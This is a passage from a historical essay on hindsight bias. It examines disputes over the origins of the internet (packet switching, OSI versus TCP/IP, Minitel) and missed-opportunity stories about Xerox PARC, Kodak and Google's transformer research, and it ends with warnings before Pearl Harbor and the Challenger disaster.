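It is harder to say how much either man influenced the ARPANET. The Irish Times' *Who's the daddy of the Net?* reports that ARPA knew nothing of Baran's work until the British pointed it out. Baran remembered many discussions with ARPA staff from the early 1960s, and said he had once chaired a session that included people who later claimed never to have heard of him. Davies remembered seeing his paper, thumb-marked and falling apart, on Roberts's desk at the Pentagon. The historian Janet Abbate, whom Baran quotes, found that Davies's colleague Roger Scantlebury had referred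 Roberts to Baran's reports, and that Roberts later described reading them as a kind of revelation. These accounts could all be true if people at ARPA heard Baran's idea, had no use for it and forgot it. Baran suspected something like this, and said he trusted only documents written at the time.

Leonard Kleinrock's 1962 doctoral thesis analysed the flow of messages through networks. The Internet Hall of Fame credits him with creating packet switching and says that Roberts used his idea to build the ARPANET. Taylor (2015), in *Peter Salus / Baran's work*, objects that Kleinrock and Roberts first made this claim in 1995, more than 25 years after the fact. In a paper published after his death, Davies argued that the thesis dealt only with message switching, an older telegraph method in which each station stores and forwards a whole message.

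All of these people had reputations at stake, but the dispute partly depends on a definition. According to Baran, the new argument seemed to be that it didn't matter whether the network cut messages into packets. Davies thought the advantages depended on the cutting, and his calculation supports him, since a long message takes much longer to store and resend than a packet. Kleinrock's mathematics could be valuable to the designers of packet networks without being the invention of packet switching. Treating it as the invention because of a resemblance would create one of Florovsky's "wrong ancestries".

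### Cyclades and X.25

By the early 1970s many engineers agreed on using packets but not on how much the network should guarantee. Telephone companies favoured virtual circuits, in which the network sets up a connection and delivers everything in order, much as it would for a phone call. The alternative was the datagram, which the network forwards separately without guaranteeing delivery or order, so the computers at each end have to detect losses and request retransmission.

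The French engineer Louis Pouzin designed the datagram for Cyclades, a research network launched in 1971. The historian Andrew Russell writes in *OSI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013) that Cerf and Kahn drew on Pouzin's design in the protocol they published in 1974. That protocol developed into TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that still runs the internet. For a time, the datagram seemed a plausible international standard. A working group that included Cerf, Pouzin and Davies agreed on a protocol in 1975 and submitted it to the CCITT, the body that set telephone standards. Telephone engineers dominated the CCITT, which rejected the protocol as too risky and untested.

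Pouzin complained loudly about national monopolies, and the French government withdrew Cyclades' funding between 1975 and 1978. Davies recalled that the telephone authority had Pouzin's team dissolved and took Pouzin onto its own staff. Cyclades lost to a more powerful opponent, but its main idea survived in the United States. The CCITT's decision discouraged Cerf so much that he gave up international standards work and joined Kahn at ARPA, where the two could develop their protocols among contractors who depended on the agency's money.

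In 1976 the CCITT issued its own standard, X.25, based on virtual circuits. X.25 networks offered businesses a dependable public service from a company they already dealt with. France's network, Transpac, attracted customers with low prices, and the government made banks use it. Britain's Post Office had experimented earlier, but with unusual protocols that X.25 soon made obsolete, and Davies thought the early start had held it back. Haigh, Russell and Dutton (2015) write in *Histories of the Internet* that people in the industry expected the contest among telephone monopolies, regulators, IBM and smaller firms to decide the future of data communication. Most observers saw the internet as an interesting and well-funded American military experiment.

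X.25 lost ground partly because offices were installing more local networks, which worked without circuits. The National Research Council's *Transport Protocols for Department of Defense Data Networks* (1985) noted that sending datagrams over a network built for circuits was fairly easy, since one could ignore the functions one didn't need. Providing circuits over a datagram network was much harder. Companies could therefore run TCP/IP over X.25 lines they already rented, and many X.25 services continued long after the internet had overtaken them.

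### The standards that governments chose

The most serious rival to TCP/IP in the 1980s was Open Systems Interconnection, or OSI, a project the International Organization for Standardization began in 1977. It was meant to let computers from any manufacturer work together, and its seven layers covered everything from cables to email. General Motors, whose plants and suppliers used largely incompatible machines, was a leading supporter. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government favoured OSI and actively opposed adopting the internet, which they saw as a non-standard American technology. In 1988 even the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers from August 1990.

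The National Research Council's 1985 report is a good record of what informed people expected. The Defense Department, which used TCP, and the National Bureau of Standards, which backed OSI's equivalent, TP-4, had asked the Council to settle their disagreement. The committee included employees of IBM, Honeywell and Digital, companies with an interest in OSI, as well as Carl Sunshine, who had helped Cerf write an early specification of TCP. It judged that the two protocols were functionally equivalent and that neither was "intrinsically superior". It expected worldwide demand for TP-4 and little demand for TCP outside the United States, and it advised the military to move towards TP-4 alone. The members disagreed only about whether to commit at once or after a demonstration of up to eighteen months. Postel (1985) circulated the letter in which a senior Defense Department official passed on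 the report and asked for action.

The forecast was wrong, but the committee recognized the difficulties. It acknowledged that no large operational system yet used TP-4, and it knew of no company with announced plans to support the OSI protocol for linking networks. It also warned that if the military delayed for several years, its networks would be almost entirely TCP-based by the late 1980s and a hasty conversion would be very expensive. This is close to what happened. The committee gave more weight to the promises of about twenty manufacturers to support TP-4, and to recent progress that had surprised even OSI's supporters. A reader who knows the result will notice the warning about delay first, but the report also gave substantial reasons to expect OSI to win.

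Russell attributes OSI's failure largely to its openness. Anyone with an interest could take part, including IBM, whose representatives skilfully steered the meetings to suit the company. Computer engineers wanted datagrams and telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits, so the committees included both, which made the standards larger and more complicated. Manufacturers also had to buy paper copies of the standards, whereas TCP/IP was free and ARPA had paid researchers to build it into widely used operating systems.

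Some people foresaw trouble for OSI. In 1978 its first chairman, Charles Bachman, asked an audience whether they could imagine ten competing computer companies, ten telephone companies and experts from ten nations agreeing on anything soon. In 1989 the OSI advocate Brian Carpenter gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. But people could doubt that OSI would arrive on time without predicting that TCP/IP would take its place.

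### Minitel, OGAS and bulletin boards

People outside laboratories and large companies had different alternatives. From the early 1980s the French telephone authority gave households free Minitel terminals, at first to replace the printed directory. People used them to book trains, check bank accounts and chat with strangers, and paid through their telephone bills. Transpac carried the traffic, and Davies says it broke down under the load and had to drop some of its customers. By 1990 Minitel had millions of users, while the internet still served mainly researchers, so an informed French observer could reasonably have taken Minitel as the model for public networks elsewhere. It declined because the terminals showed only text and crude graphics, most services charged by the minute, and the telephone authority controlled the system. Minitel ran for some thirty years, until 2012, though people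 often call it a failure.

In the early 1960s the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov began planning OGAS, a network of thousands of computing centres that would collect production data and help officials run the planned economy. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics, the science of control and communication, could bring a tremendous advantage by 1970. But Baran, speaking four decades later, remembered the Soviet Union as far behind in digital technology. In 1970 the Soviet leadership declined to fund the full plan. The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames rivalry between ministries more than technical weakness, and *Internet Histories* cites research on how Soviet networks mirrored the organisation and politics of the state. Writers often call OGAS the "Soviet internet",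 a label that implies a purpose its planners did not have.

Hobbyists built bulletin boards for very little money. From 1978, anyone with a home computer, a modem and a telephone line could let other people dial in to leave messages and swap files. FidoNet, which began in 1984, passed messages between boards at night, when calls were cheap, and linked tens of thousands of them by the mid-1990s. Haigh and colleagues list bulletin boards among the technologies that overshadowed the internet for most of its development. But each line could serve only one caller at a time, and reaching a distant board meant a long-distance call. In *The Modem World* (2022), Kevin Driscoll argues that the boards did not simply die out, since many operators became internet service providers and their users brought habits of online conversation and moderation to the internet.

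### The end-to-end principle

Engineers and campaigners often say that the internet rests on a founding principle, the end-to-end principle, which holds that the network should stay simple and leave the complicated work to the computers at its edges. The classic statement of it came in 1981, seven years after Cerf and Kahn's paper, when Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark presented *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. Their main example was sending a file:

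1. Errors can creep in while a computer reads or copies the file, as well as on the lines between computers.
2. Checks inside the network catch only the errors that happen there.
3. So the receiving computer has to check the whole file anyway.
4. Once it does, checks inside the network may save time, but they can't guarantee a correct file.

Parts of the idea are older. Baran's 1964 plan placed the most complex logic at the edges of the network, though his switches also kept a copy of each packet until the next switch confirmed that it had arrived. In Cyclades, the computers at the ends recovered lost packets. Cerf and Kahn also had a practical reason for requiring little of each network. They wanted to connect existing cable, radio and satellite networks that they could not redesign, and nearly any network can forward a datagram.

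The designers therefore intended the network to be simple, but largely because simplicity made a difficult job possible. The general justification came later, and others then extended it to questions it had not originally addressed. Haigh and colleagues note that people have appealed to the internet's supposed nature to argue, among other things, that carriers should treat all data alike. That policy may be good, but an argument about checking files for errors does not establish that it is. Clark told one of the three historians that he would have designed the internet differently had he known how it would develop.

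### Weak security and short addresses

TCP/IP did not originally encrypt data or verify who had sent it. Its military sponsors certainly imagined attackers, although a common explanation for the omission is that the designers were a small group of colleagues who trusted one another and never did. That explanation is partly true of the researchers who used TCP/IP. But Baran had proposed two layers of encryption in 1964, and by 1985, according to the National Research Council, the Defense Department planned to use encryption equipment to separate networks with different levels of secrecy. It also planned to add end-to-end encryption when the technology was ready, probably in the late 1980s. Leaving such protection out of the basic protocols was easier because military encryption was secret and university researchers could not have used it freely.

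When Clark listed the internet's original design goals in 1988, he put surviving damage near the top and did not include security. That omission looks like carelessness now that banks and hospitals depend on the network. It is not clear that OSI would have been more secure, since the 1985 committee found no significant technical reason to prefer either the OSI or the internet protocols for security.

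The 32-bit address has a simpler history. Every computer on the internet needs an address, and 32 bits allow about 4.3 billion of them. In their 1974 paper, Cerf and Kahn had left room for 256 networks, which they thought "sufficient for the foreseeable future". Cerf later recalled that engineers argued over longer addresses and that he settled on 32 bits in 1977 because that was enough for an experiment. His account is convenient for him, but it fits the circumstances, because the ARPANET then connected only about a hundred computers. The experimental version became permanent because people kept joining the network that used it.

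By 1992 the limit was a pressing problem. Several internet leaders recommended a replacement based on an OSI protocol, and hundreds of engineers revolted. Russell attributes the revolt to prejudice against anything from OSI. In *OSI*, an email response to Russell's article, Crocker (2013) calls that a gross mischaracterisation. Crocker, who was in the internet's technical leadership at the time, thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance and says the engineers were angry because their leaders had chosen it before the evaluation was finished. The replacement they eventually adopted has much longer addresses. It dates from 1996 but carried only about 1 per cent of internet traffic in 2013.

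### The standard story and its critics

Most histories of the internet go from packet switching to the ARPANET, TCP/IP and then the web. Haigh and colleagues trace this outline mainly to Abbate's *Inventing the Internet* (1999) and a 1998 essay by the historian Roy Rosenzweig. Both works qualify it. Abbate avoids naming a single inventor and covers X.25 and European networks, while Rosenzweig argued that a full history would have to combine the Cold War military with the counterculture of the 1960s. The critics object mainly to later writers who kept the outline without the qualifications, which is much the same complaint Butterfield made about abridged histories.

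Haigh and colleagues object that histories of the internet's origins tend to become Whig history, that they leave out networks that did not use TCP/IP, and that they rely too heavily on the recollections of the winners. The first two objections are connected, because what counts as an origin depends on what people mean by "the internet". When Haigh and colleagues were writing, Netflix accounted for about a quarter of North American internet traffic. TCP/IP made Netflix possible, but Netflix's history also includes video libraries, mail-order companies and cable television, which few people saw as part of the internet's history at the time. A definition of the internet broad enough to include them is a problem because it leaves almost nothing out. A history of TCP/IP alone is a reasonable answer to a narrower question, provided that nobody takes it for the history of everything people do online.

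Political arguments have encouraged simpler stories. After President Obama cited the internet in 2012 as a success of government research, Gordon Crovitz credited business instead, especially Xerox, in a Wall Street Journal column. The writer Steven Johnson replied in the New York Times that networks of people sharing their work freely had built it. Haigh and colleagues criticise Crovitz for confusing the technologies and Johnson for omitting the Defense Department's generous and steady funding, which they consider the decisive factor in the growth of TCP/IP.

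In 2006 Russell published an article that used OSI mainly as a foil for the internet, because his sources on the ARPANET and the internet described it that way. Veterans of OSI then wrote to him, and one, John Day, told him he had missed much of the story. Russell admits it took him a while to cool down. He then interviewed people from the losing side and searched the archives, and his later history gives that side a much larger place.

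Defenders of the standard story can reply that TCP/IP won for reasons people could see at the time. In *OSI*, another email about Russell's article, Chiappa (2013) calls the article fairly accurate but too focused on the standards process. TCP/IP had a head start, and a network becomes more useful as more people join it. Even Pouzin, who had no reason to favour the Americans, wrote in 1991 that governments and companies always recommended OSI, but that TCP-based products made it quicker and easier to connect different systems.

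This reply is convincing for the years around 1990, but less so for 1985, when a committee that knew about TCP's head start still expected OSI to overtake it. The merits were also less the quality of the design than price, working software and existing users, all of which owed a great deal to American public money. They can explain why engineers chose TCP/IP to connect their computers, but not why hundreds of millions of people would soon want to use the internet. The web became public only in 1991, the main American backbone excluded commercial traffic until 1992, and as late as 1995 well-known commentators were predicting that the internet would fail.

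## Missed-opportunity stories about Xerox PARC and Kodak

Few people remember the committee that expected OSI to win in 1985, but companies that misjudged a technology can become proverbial. Xerox's research centre in California, PARC, built a personal computer in the 1970s, and Apple and Microsoft made the money. An engineer at Kodak built a digital camera in 1975, and the company went bankrupt in 2012. Writers usually turn these events into missed-opportunity narratives, stories in which a firm held a future success in its hands and failed to see it. The argument has four premises, which people seldom state:

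1. The firm already had the product that later succeeded.
2. People there could have known how valuable it would be.
3. The firm could have made money from it.
4. Its managers let it go because they did not see what they had.

Knowing that personal computers and digital cameras succeeded makes all four claims seem plausible, but their success isn't direct evidence for any of them. It is especially weak evidence for the third, because the same product can make one company rich and ruin another.

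### The copier that Kodak turned down

*The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) describes how Xerox itself grew out of an opportunity that other companies missed. In the late 1950s Haloid, a small company later renamed Xerox, had developed the Model 914, a plain-paper office copier. Haloid looked for a larger partner to market the machine, but Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined. IBM's consultants, Arthur D. Little, reported that the 914 had "no future in the office-copying-equipment market".

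The consultants had good reasons. A typical office copier sold for $300 and made 15 to 20 copies a day, while the 914 would cost about $2,000 just to manufacture. Haloid leased the machine instead, for $95 a month with 2,000 copies included and a charge of 4 cents for each extra one. Customers turned out to make about 2,000 copies a day, which brought the monthly bill to roughly $1,600 over 20 working days. Haloid's revenue grew from $30 million to $2.5 billion by 1972.

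Kodak had been offered one of the most profitable machines of the century, but the machine's value depended on a pricing scheme the consultants had not considered and a demand for copies nobody had observed. Even Haloid's president, who risked the company on the 914, had not expected people to use it so much.

### The Alto and the Star

Xerox set up PARC in 1970, and by 1975 researchers there had the Alto, a single-user computer with a mouse and a screen that could display pictures. Low (2019) explains that they expected falling costs to make such machines affordable eventually, and that Xerox's wealth let them ignore the cost until then. Each Alto cost more than $10,000 to build, whereas the Apple II sold for about $1,300 in 1977. Xerox therefore had a working preview of the personal computer, but not yet the product.

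Xerox did try to sell what PARC had invented, though corporate executives resisted at first. They had some reason to be wary of computers, because Xerox had paid about a billion dollars for a computer company in 1969 and closed it in 1975. Top managers were also preoccupied with defending the copier business against Japanese competitors, according to strategy+business. In 1981 Xerox launched the Star, an office workstation based on PARC's work, at $16,995. With the network and shared printer it needed, a system for three users cost over $100,000. IBM's first personal computer, released the same year, started at under $1,600. By the usual estimate, Xerox sold about 25,000 Stars.

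Xerox's managers did not overlook the Star, since they launched it as a product. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue that Xerox sold it the way it sold copiers, as a complete system that worked only with Xerox equipment, through a sales force that dealt with the largest companies. That was probably a mistake, but one about customers and prices rather than a failure to notice the technology.

The best-known episode is Steve Jobs's visit to PARC in December 1979, when he saw the kind of interface that Apple later used in the Macintosh. Xerox agreed to the visit in a deal that let it buy about $1 million of Apple shares, which were worth many times as much when Apple went public a year later. Apple still had years of work ahead. The designer Dean Hovey recalled Jobs asking for a mouse that would cost about $15 to make, when PARC's cost about $300. Apple's first computer with such an interface, the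 Lisa of 1983, cost nearly $10,000 and, like Xerox's Star, sold badly. If Apple had stopped there, the Star's failure might now look like evidence that the public did not want graphical interfaces yet.

### What Xerox earned from PARC

PARC's laser printer was a great success for Xerox. It went on sale in 1977 and fitted the copier business well, because customers printed in large volumes and needed the same kind of service. An essay on ETHW, a wiki on the history of engineering, quotes a claim that the printer made billions and paid for every other project at PARC many times over. If that is right, the story that Xerox got nothing for its money is wrong, though Xerox may still have been able to earn far more.

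The companies started by researchers who left Xerox provide a better test of what it missed. In *Graceful exits and missed opportunities*, Chesbrough (2002) studied 35 of these spin-offs from Xerox's research centres between 1979 and 1998. He found that after an early hands-off period, Xerox managed the departures deliberately and kept the ventures that suited its strategy, rather than simply letting its technology go. He still concludes that Xerox missed an opportunity, since some of the companies it let go prospered. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom examine six of the 35 in detail.

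| Company | Technology | First plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Com | Ethernet, for linking computers | Sell through its own sales force | Sold network cards for IBM PCs through independent dealers; worth about $17 billion in June 2000 |
| Adobe | Software that describes pages to printers | Sell complete publishing systems | Licensed the software to Apple and others; worth over $15 billion in June 2000 |
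| SynOptics | Fast office networks | Install fibre-optic cable | Used copper wires that customers already had, and succeeded |
| Metaphor | Database searches for non-programmers | Sell complete systems | Kept to its plan; IBM bought it in 1991 for less than investors had put in |
| LiveWorks | Electronic whiteboards | Sell through Xerox's sales force | Closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars |
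| Documentum | Document management | Sell software for customers' existing machines | Worth $323 million after its first day of trading in 1996 |

The founders of 3Com, Adobe and SynOptics believed in their technology enough to leave secure jobs, yet all three companies succeeded with a plan other than their first. Adobe's licensing plan came from Steve Jobs, and Adobe's Charles Geschke said of it that "it wasn't there in the beginning". If the founders could not foresee how their technology would make money, it is hard to blame Xerox's managers for failing to foresee it.

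Other details look different without hindsight. In 1979 Xerox licensed its Ethernet patents to 3Com's founder, Robert Metcalfe, for $1,000. The licence was not exclusive, and Xerox wanted other manufacturers to adopt Ethernet so that their computers would work with its printers. The fee sounds absurd beside a value of $17 billion, but the size of the missed opportunity depends on when it is measured. The $17 billion dates from June 2000, near the height of the boom in technology shares. Hewlett-Packard bought 3Com ten years later for about $2.7 billion, while Adobe became far more valuable than Xerox.

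Chesbrough and Rosenbloom may themselves be influenced by hindsight. They praise Metcalfe's persistence in expecting a mass market for office computers, but fault Metaphor's founders for hardly changing their plan. David Liddle, one of the founders, told them that selling complete systems was the only choice in 1982 because there were no common standards to build on. If Metaphor had succeeded, a historian could have described its consistency as vision. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom also picked their six companies to illustrate different approaches, so the companies can't be used to estimate how often spin-offs succeed.

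### Two histories of PARC

The two best-known books about PARC reach different conclusions. *Fumbling the Future* (1988), by Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander, asserts the first and fourth premises in its subtitle, "How Xerox Invented, Then Ignored, the First Personal Computer". Much of the book concerns executives and corporate politics. Michael Hiltzik's *Dealers of Lightning* (1999) concentrates on the researchers and closes by asking whether Xerox really blew its chance. Hiltzik doubts that it did, partly because the laser printer repaid the investment and partly because a copier company was unlikely to dominate a new industry.

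Smith and Alexander wrote when Apple and Compaq were making large profits from personal computers. By 1999 Apple had come close to bankruptcy and IBM was struggling to make money from PCs, so inventing the personal computer no longer looked certain to make a company rich. Hiltzik's verdict is more convincing, but he also knew the later results, which happened to favour Xerox.

### Kodak's digital camera

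Steve Sasson's 1975 camera weighed about 3.6 kilograms and took 23 seconds to record one black-and-white picture of 10,000 pixels on a cassette tape. Viewing the picture required a television and a special playback unit. Sasson later recalled telling managers that digital cameras might compete with film in 15 to 20 years. The light sensor came from Fairchild Semiconductor, so even the prototype depended on a part that any rival could buy.

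Kodak also had a more formal warning from its head of market intelligence, Vincent Barabba, who studied the threat in 1981 after Sony showed an electronic camera. According to his book *The Decision Loom* (2011), he concluded that digital photography could replace film but that Kodak had about ten years to prepare. The original study would be better evidence than the book, which was published thirty years later. People's memories of their forecasts are unreliable, as the founders of failed start-ups showed.

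If the account is accurate, somebody at Kodak saw what was coming, and the second premise is partly true. The timing was much harder to predict. Kodak's film sales did not start to fall until 2001, and in 1996 the company was still worth more than $26 billion. If Kodak had left film by 1991, it would have given up about ten years of large profits.

Kodak's managers prepared for film's decline by investing billions of dollars in copiers, drugs and digital photography between the 1970s and the 1990s. By the mid-2000s, Kodak was the leading seller of digital cameras in the United States. According to *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (Shih, 2016), senior managers constantly tracked how fast digital pictures were replacing film. They avoided discussing the decline in public for fear of hastening it, and critics mistook their silence for ignorance. Historians who rely on Kodak's public statements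 could make the same mistake.

### Why skill in making film did not help

Shih's main argument concerns the third premise. Colour film was very hard to make. Kodak coated wide rolls of plastic with up to 24 layers of chemicals, at precise thicknesses, while the rolls moved at 300 feet a minute in the dark. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could compete seriously. Digital cameras, by contrast, were made of electronic components that suppliers would sell to anyone, and a good engineer could build one without decades of experience. Hundreds of companies entered the market, and profit margins were low.

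Kodak did important research on image sensors and developed the colour filter used in almost all of them today, but semiconductors were far from what it did best. Its film business was also hard to shrink. Film goes stale, so Kodak had to make less at a time as sales fell, which raised the cost of each roll. Shops that had earned large profits from developing pictures had no reason to stay loyal to Kodak when customers stopped bringing in film.

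Kodak's lead in digital cameras did not last, because people began taking pictures with their phones, which eventually replaced most cameras. Sasson's prototype makes it easy to overlook this and think that Kodak already had the key invention in 1975. A reader who commented on Shih's article doubted that Kodak could have beaten Apple to the iPhone or Facebook to social networks. Kodak went on to spend heavily on inkjet printers, where established companies such as HP and Canon were strong, and filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012.

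Shih ran Kodak's digital division, so he is defending his own record as well as his colleagues'. He joined only in 1997. Stephen Waybright, who had worked at Kodak since 1983, mostly on digital imaging, objected in a comment reproduced by MIT Sloan Management Review that the crucial years came before Shih arrived. Shih's evidence is good for the late 1990s, when managers plainly knew about the threat, but it doesn't show whether Kodak should have moved faster in the 1980s.

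### Fujifilm

Popular accounts usually cite Fujifilm as evidence that Kodak could have survived, saying that it moved successfully into digital cameras while Kodak clung to film. King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, call this a myth. Fujifilm's few cameras barely covered their operating costs, and the company prospered by using its knowledge of chemicals and information technology in coatings, cosmetics and document processing. Much of the document business came from Fuji Xerox, a joint venture with Xerox that Fujifilm had taken control of in 2001.

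The comparison with Fujifilm shows that a film maker could survive, but it is weaker evidence that Kodak's managers should have known how. Kodak had a chemicals business, Eastman Chemical, and spun it off in 1994, when film was still highly profitable and concentrating on photography seemed reasonable. Shih agrees that Kodak might have done better with Fujifilm's strategy, but it would have meant abandoning a great consumer brand. Fujifilm is also the only success among the three big film makers. Agfa-Gevaert sold its consumer film business in 2004, and the new owner was insolvent within a year. A writer who compared Kodak with Agfa instead would probably conclude that film makers were doomed.

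### Disruption theory

The Harvard professor Clayton Christensen turned stories of this kind into a general theory of what he called disruptive innovation in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). He argued that leading firms keep improving their products for their best customers until the products are better than most people need. Meanwhile, newcomers sell something cheaper and simpler to customers the leaders neglect. The leaders could respond but do not, and by the time the new product is good enough for everyone, it is too late for them to respond.

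King and Baatartogtokh checked 77 examples from two of Christensen's books by consulting 79 experts, including historians and business professors. They did not mention Christensen's theory until the end of each interview.

| Element of the theory | Cases that had it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
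| Established firms could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

This is a poor result for examples that Christensen and his co-author chose themselves. Part of the reason is that a case had to show all four elements, so the total could never exceed the 17 cases with excessive improvement. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) calls the test very literal and recommends a more cautious reading. There was only about one expert per case, so nobody can tell how often two experts would have agreed.

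In 30 of the 77 cases, experts thought the established firms had been unable to respond, which is the most relevant finding for the missed-opportunity story. Sawmills, for example, could not have become plastics manufacturers. But the experts knew how each case had ended, and saying that a firm could not have responded is a judgement about inevitability. Besides making some failures look more foolish, hindsight may have led the experts to see others as more hopeless than they were.

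Predictions are a fairer test of a theory because they are made before the outcome is known. Christensen expected makers of 2.5-inch disk drives to lose out to makers of 1.8-inch drives. He told a sceptical executive that he was making exactly the mistake the theory warned against, but the executive was right. In 2003 Christensen and his co-author also predicted that ultrasound would displace other kinds of medical imaging, which had not happened by 2015. Critics selected these failures, though, and calculating a success rate would require a list of everything he predicted.

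Kodak was not among the 77 cases, but Christensen often used it as an example and had worked with the company, according to *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*. He usually advised companies to set up a separate unit, free of the old business, to compete with newcomers. Kodak did this from the mid-1990s until 2003, and the unit won a leading share of the camera market. Kodak still failed, which is hard to explain by saying that it did not see the threat.

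### Managers who were warned

Some managers did fail to act on clear warnings, and King and Baatartogtokh still consider the theory of disruptive innovation a useful reminder of this. Higher-end bookshops dismissed the chain stores opening in shopping malls. The meatpackers Swift and Armour dismissed boxed beef because their own attempts at selling frozen beef had failed, and a historian of the industry said they later realized their mistake. Servicing copiers was part of Xerox's own business, but its managers seem to have misunderstood how much Canon's new toner system would reduce the cost and trouble of doing it.

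Adobe is the strongest case of a missed opportunity at PARC. Its founders, John Warnock and Charles Geschke, spent over a year urging Xerox to let other manufacturers use its page-description software. Robert Adams, who ran the printing division, replied that he could not see how Xerox would make money by giving it away. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom think he was at least partly right. But Xerox could have benefited without running the business itself. It owned more than 30 per cent of Documentum when that company went public in 1996, and made a handsome return. Xerox could have taken shares in departing researchers' companies without predicting which ones would succeed, and it already knew from its Apple investment how profitable such a stake could be.

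Shih concedes that Kodak's managers did not fully recognise what digital cameras would do to printing. People who had paid to print every picture on a roll, good or bad, could now look at their pictures on a screen. This was a real failure of foresight about Kodak's customers, and the company's later investment in inkjet printers suggests that the failure persisted.

These charges are narrower than the popular ones because they concern particular proposals and assumptions, which historians can compare with what managers knew at the time.

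### Google and the transformer

Google shows how such judgements change while events are still going on. Early comparisons with PARC were compliments. *If Xerox PARC Invented the PC, Google Invented the Internet* (Gianchandani, 2012) quotes an August 2012 Wired article that called Google "the Xerox PARC of the cloud computing age". Mediapost's *A Tale of Two Research Philosophies* (December 2013) contrasted the two, presenting Google as the company that tied research to strategy. Google's co-founder Larry Page had drawn the usual lesson that year, remarking that Xerox "weren't focused on commercialization".

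In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A column in The Japan Times (2023), written after the transformer's importance was widely known, said they did so without "realizing the magnitude of what they'd discovered". A longer version in Advisor Perspectives (2023) adds that publishing was not unusual, since technology companies often shared new methods to get feedback and attract talent. Google also built language models but kept them mostly as research projects. O'Brien (2023) reported that the novelist Robin Sloan tried a writing assistant based on Google's research before ChatGPT existed and soon found it of little use to him.

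After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the comparison with PARC became a criticism of Google. The entrepreneur Pieter Levels called Google's situation a textbook case of what had happened to PARC, "but worse", because the companies using Google's inventions were now attacking its search business. In February 2023, after an error in an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard helped wipe about $100 billion off the company's market value, The Conversation reported that many people were asking whether this was Google's "Kodak moment", but suggested that the phrase might be overstated. The blog post *Short Google* (2025) was still using the phrase in July 2025. On 6 October that year, *Google Part III* (2025), an episode of the business podcast Acquired, said that Google faced "the greatest innovator's dilemma in history".

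Seven weeks later Google had released Gemini 3, and its shares were rising sharply. An analyst told Fortune (2025) that Google had "arguably always been the dark horse in this AI race" and was "a sleeping giant that is now fully awake". Big Technology (2025) wrote that people had speculated about the chief executive's job in January, but that no serious person would question it now. On 2 December Goldman (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sounded an alarm over Google, three years after Google had declared a "Code Red" over ChatGPT.

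The analyst's "always" had some basis. In 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis had already written that Google, the sleeping giant, had woken and would soon far exceed the computing power used to train GPT-4. DailyAI's *Google turns 25* reports that Altman mocked the post. So somebody did foresee the comeback, but the press in 2023 also carried confident predictions of decline.

By the summer of 2026 opinion had turned again. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reports that Google had promised a major model for June that never appeared, and that some people had begun to doubt the company. When Gemini 4 launched on 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced that Google was "back" among the top three AI developers. Four weeks later Artificial Analysis ranked a newer version, Gemini 4 Carbon, first on its overall index. Faisal (2026), in *Google's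 Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that another version led the LiveBench test in November, ahead of models from both companies.

These articles are mostly by different writers, so they show that published opinion changed but can't show that any one person misremembered a forecast. Some of the change was justified. Google's recovery is good evidence that it had kept the skills and computing power to compete, which people who compared it to Kodak had doubted. It is much weaker evidence about whether Google should have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. Google could have been too slow in 2021 and still have recovered by 2025. Whether it was wise to publish the transformer in 2017 also didn't change in the seven weeks from October 2025.

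## Why past warnings come to look obvious or foolish

Vincent Barabba's 1981 warning to Kodak is well known because digital photography did replace film. If it had not, hardly anyone would remember his study, and Kodak's managers would look sensible for staying with film. Knowing the outcome makes some warnings look obvious and others foolish, partly because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest.

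### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised a government that had plenty of intelligence about Japan. She distinguished signals, which pointed to the attack, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), an article from RAND, where she worked, summarizes her explanation as a failure to see the signals amid the noise.

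Other reports had warned of attacks on Siberia, the Philippines, the Dutch East Indies and, most often, the Panama Canal, according to History News Network. Japan did attack the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, so some of the reports that distracted attention from Hawaii were accurate. An investigator in 1942 knew that Japan had not attacked Panama and could set aside those reports as noise, but an analyst in November 1941 could not. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* adds that earlier false alarms had made America less vigilant, and that planners could hardly believe Japan would start a war it had no hope of winning.

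Issuing a warning also carries a risk. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who can either alert a decision maker at once or wait for clearer signals, and applies the model to Pearl Harbor. Waiting may leave too little time to respond, but alerting decision makers too readily produces false alarms that make them stop listening. That second danger is easy to overlook after an attack, when the harm from waiting is obvious.

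### The cost of heeding every warning

In his 2007 post *Hindsight bias*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar argument to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold. He argued that preventing the disaster would have required NASA to deal with every warning that looked as serious as the one about the seals. If there were a hundred such warnings and one came true, a historian would see one cheap repair that nobody made, although the managers would have had to pay for a hundred repairs to prevent the disaster.

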